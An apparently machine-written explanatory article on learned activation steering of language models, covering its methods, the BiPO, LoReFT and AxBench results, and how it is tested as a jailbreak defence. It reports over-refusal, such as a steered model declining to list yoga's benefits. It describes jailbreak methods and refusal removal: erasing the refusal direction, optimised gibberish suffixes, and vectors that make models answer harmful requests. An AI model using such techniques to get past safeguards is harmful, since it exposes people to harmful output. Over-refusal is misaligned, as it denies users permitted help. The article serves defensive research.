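# Learned activation steering of language models and its evaluation as a defence

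## What activation steering is and what it means to learn it

Activation steering controls a language model by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. In the simplest form, an operator adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations, which shifts the output towards a topic, a style or a kind of behaviour. Some steering vectors come from subtracting one average of activations from another. Others come from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the vector until the model's output meets a stated objective. An edit trained this way is a learned intervention. Researchers have used steering to study how models represent ideas, to change the tone and subject of their answers, and to make them more or less willing to refuse requests. Because steering can affect refusals, it is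 a candidate defence against people who try to persuade a model to break its rules.

### What there is to edit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this stack in the terms that steering research now uses. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. Part of each layer, called attention, also carries information from the streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones,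 so the model's state at the end of a question can depend on how the question began. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, so a vector added from outside enters the stream in the same way as a layer's output and stays there unless a later layer removes it.

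### The edit itself

The basic operation is one line of arithmetic:

new activation = old activation + steering factor × steering vector

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1, 4), and the steering vector is (3, −1). With a steering factor of 2, the new activation is (1, 4) + 2 × (3, −1) = (7, 2), which the later layers use in place of (1, 4). A factor of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a factor of −1 gives (−2, 5), which pushes the model away from whatever the vector represents.

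The operator also has to choose a layer and a set of tokens. Too large a factor spoils the text, and factors do not carry over between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) settled on a factor of 100 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Meta's Llama 3 8B, although the vectors for both models had length one.

A second operation removes a direction from the activation by subtracting however much of the vector the activation already contains. For the activation (5, 5) and the same vector, (3, −1), the dot product is 5 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = 10. The squared length of the vector is also 10, so the operation subtracts the vector once. The result is (2, 6), whose dot product with the vector is 0.

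### Computing a vector by subtraction

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love", ran it again on "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they added the difference to its activations, the model continued the words "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

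A vector computed from one pair of words is noisy, so the standard method is difference of means. The researcher collects examples that show a concept (some content or a rule, such as "mention casinos") and examples that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose the activations are (5, 3) and (3, 1) for the examples with the concept, and (1, 2) and (1, 4) for those without it. The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), and their difference is (3, −1), the vector used above. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 examples in each group.

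*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) made the two groups as alike as possible. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so most of what was unrelated to the behaviour cancelled out. One target behaviour was corrigibility, or willingness to let developers correct or change the model. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. The vector alone raised this to 0.83, a written instruction alone to 0.79, and the two together to 0.93. The same procedure failed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, where adding the vector moved the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

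Such failures are unsurprising because the subtraction finds where two groups of activations differ, without checking how the vector will affect the output.

### Training a vector

Training makes that check part of the procedure. It needs examples of the desired output and a loss, which is a number that falls as the steered model does better. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the steered model gives to the desired text. For a single token, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.69 as that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

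*ChainSearch* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, writes the task compactly: choose the v that minimises the sum over examples i of L(M(hᵢ + v), aᵢ). Here M is the model, hᵢ is the activation for example i, aᵢ is the desired answer and L is the loss. The search goes in a loop:

1. Add the current v to the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Run the remaining layers and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through those layers to get the gradient, which gives, for each number in v, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly.
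4. Move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and start again.

Suppose v starts at (0, 0), the gradient is (−2, 0.5) and the step size is 0.1. After one step, v is (0.2, −0.05). The gradient passes through the model's weights, but the procedure never updates them, so researchers call the model frozen. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained vectors this way from a random start. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) starts from zero and caps the vector's length throughout training. *SALSA* (2026) applies the same method to models that take speech as input.

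Training a vector gives more control than difference of means, but it takes more memory and time because it needs the backward pass as well as forward runs of the model. Using difference of means, Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Training can also find a vector that achieves a low loss but works badly in use. *ChainSearch* computes its loss on the final answer alone, with the model's earlier reasoning held fixed, so a low loss does not guarantee that the model will reason its way to a correct answer from scratch. The study therefore separately tests the steered model by having it write new responses.

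A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell the two groups of activations apart, and its weights can serve as a steering vector. This is a halfway case because the vector comes from training, but the loss measures how well the probe sorts activations, not what the model outputs.

The loop does not require v to be a single fixed vector. A researcher can replace it with a gate that sets the steering strength at each token, or with a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another computation. *HYPERSTEER* by Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) uses a hypernetwork that turns a written instruction into a steering vector.

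### Instructions, fine-tuning and steering

Steering is an alternative to two older ways of changing what a model does, prompt steering and fine-tuning. Prompt steering gives the model a written instruction. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, often with LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

| Method | What it changes | Who can use it | What sets its strength |
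|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | The text that the model reads | Anyone who can write to the model, users included | The wording |
| Full fine-tuning | The weights | Whoever holds the weights and can train them | The data and the amount of training |
| LoRA | A small low-rank addition to the weights | Whoever holds the weights and can train the addition | Training, and a factor on the addition |
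| Activation steering | The activations during a run | Whoever runs the model and can edit its internal state | The steering factor |

A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA freezes this matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. At rank 4, the two have 32,768 entries in total. A steering vector for the same model has 4,096 entries. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that an operator can merge the LoRA product into the original weights, after which it adds no overhead when the model runs. Merging is impractical when one server has to switch between many LoRA products.

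Sun and colleagues place steering between prompting and changing the model's weights. It leaves the weights alone but can affect the model in ways an ordinary prompt cannot. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, add that a prompt has no setting for making a behaviour slightly stronger or weaker. But prompting needs no training or access to the model's internals, and customers who reach a model only through a company's interface usually have no other option. A steering method therefore has to offer enough over prompting to justify the extra work.

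### The refusal direction

The most important steering vector for safety work is the one that controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between their mean activations at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's text. From these candidates they kept the vector that best switched refusal on when added and off when erased. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests; Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing it at every layer made them answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a name for this effect and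 leave open whether the vector represents refusal, harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later findings that complicate the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while it complies.

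### Why steering might work as a defence

A jailbreak is a prompt built to get a harmful answer past a model's safety training. *AdaSteer* (2025) describes an attack method as a function that takes a plain harmful request and returns a disguised or extended version with the same aim.

Operators commonly rely on a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads along with the user's message. Both are text, so a user can write that the earlier instructions no longer apply, and the model sometimes goes along with it. Stressing the system prompt does not help much. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), doing so barely changed the pattern of attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that gave too much weight to the lower-priority text.

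Steering changes the model's residual stream rather than its prompt, so the user of a hosted model, who controls only the text, cannot subtract the operator's vector. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) make this argument explicitly in *Antidistillation is Cheap*. To stop competitors from training a copy of a model on its answers, they steer the answers given to suspected copiers towards styles that are hard to learn from, such as dense jargon. In their example, a counter-instruction demanding plain English cancelled a written instruction to use jargon, but did not cancel steering towards jargon. The evidence is thin, because they print only one answer per condition, the two answers concern different arithmetic problems, and they give no success rate for the comparison.

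The argument also has a gap, because users cannot edit activations directly but do supply much of the text from which the model computes them. In the example above, an operator who steers with a factor of 2 adds (6, −2). An attacker who finds wording that moves the activation from (1, 4) to (−5, 6) cancels this change, since steering then returns the activation to (1, 4). Only experiments can show whether such wording exists for a real model, but text can certainly move activations along the direction that matters. Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised string of gibberish to 128 harmful instructions for the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. The string reduced the refusal direction from strongly present to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had no such effect. They studied only one string and one model, but the result shows that such shifts are possible.

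An edit can be unsafe even if attackers cannot touch it. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the operator steered models for innocent reasons, such as reducing refusals of harmless requests or getting answers in the data format JSON. The attacker could neither see nor control the steering, but the steered models still became easier to jailbreak. The argument that attackers cannot touch the steering also applies only to hosted models, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the steering.

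That users cannot undo steering is therefore a hypothesis, and the way to test it is to attack steered models.

### How to test a defence

The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully when attacked. This depends heavily on the set-up, so rates from different studies are seldom comparable. For example, when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama 2 7B, the rate on 159 test requests was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

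A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is weak evidence for a steering defence unless the false refusal rate is reported too. The false refusal rate is how often a model refuses harmless requests, a fault called over-refusal. With steering, it is hard to lower the attack success rate without raising the false refusal rate. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 kinds of request, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Yet increasing the steering factor on any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, along nearly the same curve.

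Test results also depend on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. In a static attack, the tester fixes the prompts in advance without regard to the defence, for example by using a list of known jailbreaks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the attack against the defended model. A steered model may pass a static test only because nobody wrote the prompts to get past steering.

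A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the details of the defence, so they can compute gradients through the steered model, much as the designer did to train the vector. They can then use those gradients to search for text that makes a harmful answer likely. Adaptive attacks do not need this much knowledge. PAIR, one of the attack methods in *Steering Externalities*, repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the model's replies, and an attacker can use it on a steered model without seeing any activations. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to defend against malicious instructions hidden in the material that a model reads. It reports the strongest attack its designers could mount and identifies the class of attack that still succeeds.

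## The first trained interventions, 2022 to 2024

Each of the first trained steering vectors was meant to make a model write one particular sentence. Over the next two years, researchers trained vectors for tasks, and then vectors that let an operator strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

### One vector for one sentence

Subramani and colleagues used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each target sentence, they adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until the frozen model produced the sentence given only the vector and a start token. The target sentences came from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. The researchers scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures word overlap and gives a perfect copy 100.

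The score depended heavily on the choice of layer. Vectors added in the sixth layer scored 100 when applied at every token and 99.8 when applied only at the first. Vectors added to the input embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output scored 7. Most later methods also steer in the middle layers.

A vector of 768 numbers takes up more computer memory than a typical sentence, so it could have stored the sentence without using the model's knowledge of English. To check, Subramani and colleagues trained vectors for shuffled sentences and for random strings of tokens. The model recovered shuffled sentences less accurately than ordinary ones, and random strings least accurately, which suggests that the vectors rely partly on the model's knowledge.

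Adding and subtracting the vectors could also change a sentence's sentiment. Subtracting the average vector of 100 negative restaurant reviews from that of 100 positive ones gave a direction for sentiment. Adding 1.5 times this direction to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed the output to "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the direction was less reliable. At a factor of 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste, and it became "the taste is unpleasant" only at a factor of 2.

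This method is of limited use for controlling a model because it needs a new round of training for every sentence, and an operator seldom knows in advance the exact sentence they want.

### The language-modelling objective

The objective behind these vectors carries over to more useful edits. Let x be a prompt, y a target response of m tokens, and p the probabilities that the model gives while the edit is active. Training minimises

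loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Each term is the negative natural log of the probability that the edited model gives to the next token of the response, given the prompt and the correct tokens so far. If a three-token response has probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.52. Subramani and colleagues used no prompt and trained each vector on one target. To train a general behaviour, a researcher adds up the loss over many prompts and responses and fits a single edit to all of them.

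This objective has two weaknesses. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. The objective also does not penalise responses the operator does not want. If good and bad answers tend to open with the same phrase, an edit can lower the loss by making that phrase more likely, which raises the probability of both.

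### LoReFT: an edit that depends on the activation

*ReFT* (2024) applies the language-modelling objective to a more flexible edit called low-rank representation fine-tuning, or LoReFT. For an activation h, the edit is

new h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

If h has d entries, R and W are matrices with r rows and d columns, and b is a list of r numbers. The rank r is small. The rows of R are directions of length one, at right angles to one another. The formula works in four steps:

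1. Rh measures how much of each of the r directions the activation contains.
2. Wh + b computes, from the same activation, how much it should contain.
3. The subtraction gives the correction.
4. Rᵀ turns the correction back into a vector with d entries, which the edit adds to h.

When r = 1, R = (0, 1), W = (2, 0) and b = −1, the activation (1, 4) has a component of 4 along the chosen direction. The target is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the edit changes the activation to (1, 1). For (3, 4) the target is 5, and the edit gives (3, 5). The same trained edit lowers the second entry in one case and raises it in the other, and adding a fixed vector cannot do this. The two basic operations of steering are special cases of this edit. If W equals R, their terms cancel and the edit always adds the same vector. If W and b are zero, it removes the activation's component along the chosen directions.

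The formula comes from interpretability research. Researchers test whether a set of directions represents a concept by replacing an activation's values along those directions with the values from a different input and checking whether the output changes accordingly. LoReFT also replaces the values, but it learns the new ones.

LoReFT edits only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, at certain layers. The researcher picks the layers and the number of tokens by trial on development data. The edit never touches the tokens that the model generates, so the extra computation does not grow with the length of the prompt or the answer, and the edit reaches the later parts of an answer only through attention back to the prompt.

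LoReFT beat LoRA on short answers but not on longer arithmetic solutions, which fits that design. On eight sets of commonsense questions with short answers, LoReFT brought Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to an average accuracy of 80.2%, against 74.7% for LoRA, while training about one twenty-seventh as many parameters. On four sets of arithmetic problems, where the model has to write out its reasoning, LoReFT scored 42.6% and LoRA 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests that the effect of the edit weakens over long outputs. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because LoReFT also did well at following instructions in open-ended text. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a LoReFT-trained Llama 2 7B to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% after full fine-tuning.

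These experiments tested LoReFT as a parameter-efficient substitute for fine-tuning and did not involve attackers. The models are long out of date, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still calls the rank-4 version a competitive baseline. At that rank, with activations of 4,096 numbers, each edit has 32,772 trained parameters, about eight times as many as a single steering vector.

### BiPO: learning from preferred and rejected responses

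Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) again uses a single fixed vector, but with a different objective. Cao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), designed it after finding a fault in the multiple-choice version of difference of means. That method uses the activations at the answer letter, on the assumption that they represent the behaviour the letter stands for. In one example, the letter stood for secretly keeping buried gold. When Cao and colleagues appended that letter, added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 continue, the model advised against keeping the gold.

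BiPO works with full responses instead. Each training example has a question q, a preferred response that shows the target behaviour and a rejected response that shows the opposite. The vector v starts at zero, and training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and toss a coin to set d to +1 or −1.
2. Add d × v to the activations of every token at one layer, and compute the probability of each response.
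3. Divide each probability by the one that the unsteered model gives to the same response, and take the logarithm. The result shows how much steering has changed that response's chances.
4. Subtract the rejected response's result from the preferred one's, and call the difference g.
5. Compute the loss, −log σ(d × β × g), and move v a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and Cao and colleagues set the constant β to 0.1. Suppose that d is +1 and that adding v triples the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. Then g = log 3 − log 0.5 = 1.79, and the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 when v is zero.

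Training uses the unsteered model as a reference, so the vector improves the training objective only by changing how likely one response is relative to the other. The idea comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO needs a separate copy of the model as a reference, but here a single model serves as both the trained model and the reference, with the vector and without it.

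The coin toss makes the training bi-directional. When d is −1, the procedure subtracts v, and the loss falls if the rejected response becomes more likely relative to the preferred one. The same vector is therefore trained to produce the behaviour when added and its opposite when subtracted.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of the coin toss by training vectors with and without it on Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 then rated the steered model's answers from 1 (rejects power or wealth) to 4 (pursues it without regard to ethics).

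| Steering factor | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, one direction | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Power-seeking, both directions | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| Wealth-seeking, one direction | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 2.50 |
| Wealth-seeking, both directions | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.59 |

Most of the effect comes from training on preferences, and the coin toss adds a little in each direction. Prompting had less effect in this test. Five examples of wealth-seeking answers in the prompt raised the rating from 1.46 to 1.68, and ten raised it to 1.63. Combining the five examples with the vector at a factor of 2 raised it to 3.40. With vectors for four such traits, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%.

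### BiPO and jailbreaks

Cao and colleagues also trained a vector to make Llama 2 answer harmful requests. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply, then trained the vector using the copy's answers as the preferred responses and ordinary refusals as the rejected ones. With the vector added, the original model answered 73% of 100 harmful test questions, up from none. It still answered none with either of two vectors computed by subtraction, one from multiple-choice questions and one from free-form text.

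Cao and colleagues subtracted the vector to use it as a defence, which they tested against three published attacks: GCG, which appends an optimised string of gibberish; DrAttack, which breaks a request into pieces and has the model reassemble them; and AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Vector subtracted | GCG | DrAttack | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
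| None | 16% | 21% | 30% |
| Multiple-choice vector | 16% | 16% | 27% |
| Free-form vector | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| BiPO vector | 0% | 2% | 1% |

These are among the earliest results for a trained vector as a defence, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. The free-form vector, which needed no gradient training, did almost as well, and on a test set of 100 questions a gap of two or three points is two or three answers. Cao and colleagues optimised the GCG strings on the unsteered model, which makes them static attacks, and report no attack optimised against the steered model. They also report no false refusal rate, so the vector may have made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

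### The Gemini trial

The most informative early test of BiPO outside small open models was Google DeepMind's attempt to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. Alex Turner, who had led the early work on adding differences of activations, and Mark Kurzeja described it in 2025. They trained the vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The vector raised the accuracy of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 percentage points. Using the same 256 questions as examples in the prompt raised it by 4 points, and LoRA raised it by 17.8. An internal customer strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

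Then Google updated the model. On the second version, the vector still helped with multiple-choice questions, raising accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The customer now preferred the prompted model. The new version was better at following instructions and learning from examples, which removed the vector's advantage. For free-form answers, the steered model had won 56.6% of head-to-head comparisons with the unsteered one on the first version of Flash, but steering made the answers slightly worse on the second. Turner called the result "largely negative", and the project ended.

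Some of the early promise also came from reversed labels in a second test of made-up answers, which had made the vectors seem to help. On closer inspection, the team also judged the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA to be a poor dataset, on which a vector could have scored well by picking up superficial patterns in the answer options. When the first version reasoned step by step, its vectors lowered MMLU scores, a side effect that had not appeared in the short-answer tests. BiPO worked about as well as plain DPO, which is consistent with the small difference in Cao and colleagues' table, and the team recommended DPO as the simpler method.

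The models in all these studies are now several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest. Ordinary prompting improved along with the model and, in this case, overtook the vectors. Any claim that steering beats prompting therefore holds only for the models tested.

### Vectors trained on a single example

*COLD-Steer* (2026) points out that BiPO and LoReFT both need many labelled examples and several passes of training, with settings that someone has to tune. The Gemini team saw a hint that far less data and training might be enough. One update on one question raised TruthfulQA accuracy by more than 10 points on the first version of the model, but the effect disappeared on the second version.

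Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised each steering vector on a single example to make a response either more or less likely. Some of the vectors also changed safety-relevant behaviour on other prompts. This is surprising because a vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and could fit one example through some quirk of its wording. One possible explanation is that the model already has a direction for the general behaviour, and using it is the easiest way to fit the example.

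Such generalisation is not guaranteed. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) adapts the method to models that describe images, to stop them from mentioning things that are not there. According to the paper, one example may not be enough to reach a good vector in a limited number of steps. Adding a term to the loss, computed by comparing the image with a second image rebuilt from the model's caption, improved results substantially.

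Broad generalisation can also be harmful. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used more than one example of a narrow task to build vectors that made models behave badly well outside that task. The harmful answers were more coherent and easier to act on than those produced by fine-tuning, although the severity varied considerably between models and layers. Designers therefore have to test a vector on prompts unrelated to its purpose.

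## January 2025: a common benchmark puts prompting ahead

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on hundreds of concepts, whereas the Gemini team had compared them on one behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier papers had mostly tested their own methods on their own tasks, which made it hard to tell which method worked best. AxBench tested twelve methods in the same way on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and prompting performed best on average.

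### Concepts and training data

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. They learn without labels, so someone has to interpret each feature afterwards. Language models have done this for many features of the Gemma models, writing short descriptions such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". *AxBench* takes these descriptions from a public website, Neuronpedia, and makes four sets of 500 concepts, one for each of layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one.

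This choice helps sparse autoencoders because every concept has a matching feature. It may also hurt them, because a feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, and adding that feature to the activations may not make the model write about the same thing.

Each concept has 144 training examples: 72 responses that contain the concept and 72 that do not. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the responses. It was instructed to work the concept in even if this made the responses somewhat less coherent, so the training data contain answers that ordinary users would not want.

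Prompting needs none of these examples. For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling the steered model to bring the concept into its answers, even where it seems out of place. The prompt can include sample answers. Such a prompt is a stronger baseline than one that only asks the model to mention the concept.

### Three ratings and one score

The test instructions, such as a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, come from AlpacaEval, a public collection of general requests for comparing chat models. GPT-4o mini gives each steered response three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, writing a short explanation before each.

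| Rating | What earns a 2 | What the judge has to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept is clearly and naturally present | Grammar and logic |
| Instruction | The response is clearly on the instruction's topic | Grammar, coherence and informativeness |
| Fluency | The text is natural and almost free of errors | Relevance and completeness |

The team found that a single overall rating did not work, because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. Fluency needs its own rating because a model can otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction.

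The steering score of a response is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A method's overall score is the ordinary average across responses and concepts.

The harmonic mean favours responses with balanced ratings. A response rated 1, 1 and 1 scores 1, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A vector that is too weak fails on the concept and one that is too strong fails on fluency or the instruction, so high ratings on the other criteria cannot make up for either failure.

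An answer can score well without being correct or useful, because the instruction rating concerns only whether it is on topic. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives an example from its own run of the benchmark. Asked to name a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school, a model steered towards dinosaurs suggested names for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel", including Jurassic Jigs and Dino-Mites. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a total score of 1.5. The steering scored well, but the user would have had to ask again to get suitable names. Later benchmarks therefore added broader measures of side effects.

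### Choosing the steering factor

The best steering factor varies from concept to concept, so a single factor for all of them would penalise methods whose vectors need different strengths. AxBench picks one for each concept and each steering method, as follows:

1. Draw ten test instructions for the concept and split them into two groups of five.
2. Generate steered responses at 14 factors between 0.2 and 5.
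3. Pick the factor with the highest average steering score on the first five instructions.
4. Report the score at that factor on the other five.

The team first scales the vector by the concept's largest measured activation, then multiplies it by the factor. The first step makes factors roughly comparable across methods.

Suppose a vector has almost no effect at a factor of 0.4 and averages 0.2 on the first group. At 1.2 it averages 1.0, and at 4 it produces gibberish and scores 0. The procedure picks 1.2 and reports the vector's average on the second group at that factor, say 0.7, even if another factor would have done better on that group. Without the split, a method could score higher because of lucky responses at one of its 14 factors.

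Five responses are still a small sample for choosing between neighbouring factors. A poor choice lowers the steering method's score, while prompting and fine-tuning require no such choice in this benchmark. An operator copying the procedure would also need a judge and a set of trial instructions for every new concept.

### ReFT-r1: one vector that detects and steers

In AxBench's second task, concept detection, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. The usual measure is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across the four sets of concepts, difference of means averaged 0.942 and sparse autoencoders averaged 0.695.

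Difference of means was very good at detecting concepts but, as the steering results show, poor at adding them. Fine-tuning was better at steering but gives no direction that a researcher can inspect or use as a detector. The team designed rank-1 representation fine-tuning, or ReFT-r1, to both detect and steer with a single trained vector w of length one.

For each token i, the method first computes a detection score from the activation hᵢ:

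aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

The score is high when the activation points along w, and zero when it points away. During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w, multiplied by that average, to the activation of every token. The loss has two parts:

loss = language-modelling loss with the edit active + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8), k is 1, and a text has three tokens with activations (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, −2). Their dot products with w are 3, 4 and −1, so the detection scores are 3, 4 and 0. The edit adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) to each of the three activations. The penalty is λ × (3 + 0), where the constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

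The language-modelling part trains the vector to make the training response more likely. The detection scores set the strength of the edit, so the vector must also align with activations in the text for the edit to have much effect. The penalty pushes the remaining scores towards zero, so that the detector responds to only a few tokens. When an operator steers with the finished vector, the strength comes from a chosen factor instead of the detection scores.

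ReFT-r1 averaged 0.938 on detection, almost the same as difference of means, and steered much better. It also needed little data. In a test on ten concepts with 6 to 144 training examples each, its performance levelled off as the number of examples grew, although the vectors for earlier layers gained more from extra data.

The team then trained ReFT-r1 vectors for up to 16,000 concepts and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to predict a vector from a concept's written description. For concepts not seen in this training, the predicted vectors for layer 20 had steering scores of 0.415 on the 2B model and 0.466 on the 9B model. Vectors trained directly on examples of the same concepts scored 0.509 and 0.630. The predicted vectors are considerably less effective, but they don't require new examples and training for each concept, which is the idea behind the later hypernetworks.

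### The ranking

The table gives the steering scores at layer 20 of both models. The highest possible score is 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.151 | 0.191 |

On average across the concept sets, the fine-tuning methods, including LoReFT and LoRA, ranked below prompting and above ReFT-r1. A plain steering vector trained only on the language-modelling objective came last, so gradient training alone does not make a vector steer well.

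The scores look low partly because the harmonic mean is zero whenever any of the three ratings is zero. Otherwise, a response scores 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average below 1 means that some responses scored zero. On the 9B model, at least 81% of the responses steered with sparse autoencoders must have received a zero on at least one rating, compared with at least 68% for difference of means and 37% for ReFT-r1. The true shares are higher if any of the other responses scored more than 1.

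Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 grew from 0.222 on the smaller model to 0.445 on the larger one. Larger models usually follow instructions better, and the Gemini team saw prompting improve in the same way when Google updated its model. But two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since the developers trained these models to follow instructions. This is a reasonable point about what activations represent, but for an operator choosing a method, the model already has that training, and prompting can use it without any more.

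Some of the team's choices favoured the other methods over ReFT-r1. To save computing time, the team chose training settings for ReFT-r1 by how well it detected concepts, but chose those for the fine-tuning methods by how well they steered. To match normal use of a model, the team also sampled text without the repetition penalty that many steering papers add. Strong steering often makes a model repeat itself, so the steering methods might have scored higher with the penalty.

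AxBench has no attacker. It tests whether a method can make the model mention the casino for a user who wants that, but not against a user who is trying to stop it. The results therefore show that the steering methods of early 2025 were worse than a prompt at ordinary control, but not whether they would hold up better than a prompt against a hostile user.

### How far the judge agrees with people

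All of these scores depend on GPT-4o mini's ratings. Yang and colleagues report that the AxBench team checked those ratings against those of five people, who each rated 30 responses from six methods on layer 20 of the 9B model. GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57.

The judge therefore agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. But a correlation of 0.58 is only moderate, since one set of ratings accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Random errors largely cancel out over 500 concepts with five scored instructions each, so they cannot explain the large gap between 1.075 and 0.191. A consistent bias towards one kind of text would not cancel out, and could matter for small gaps such as that between 0.178 and 0.151.

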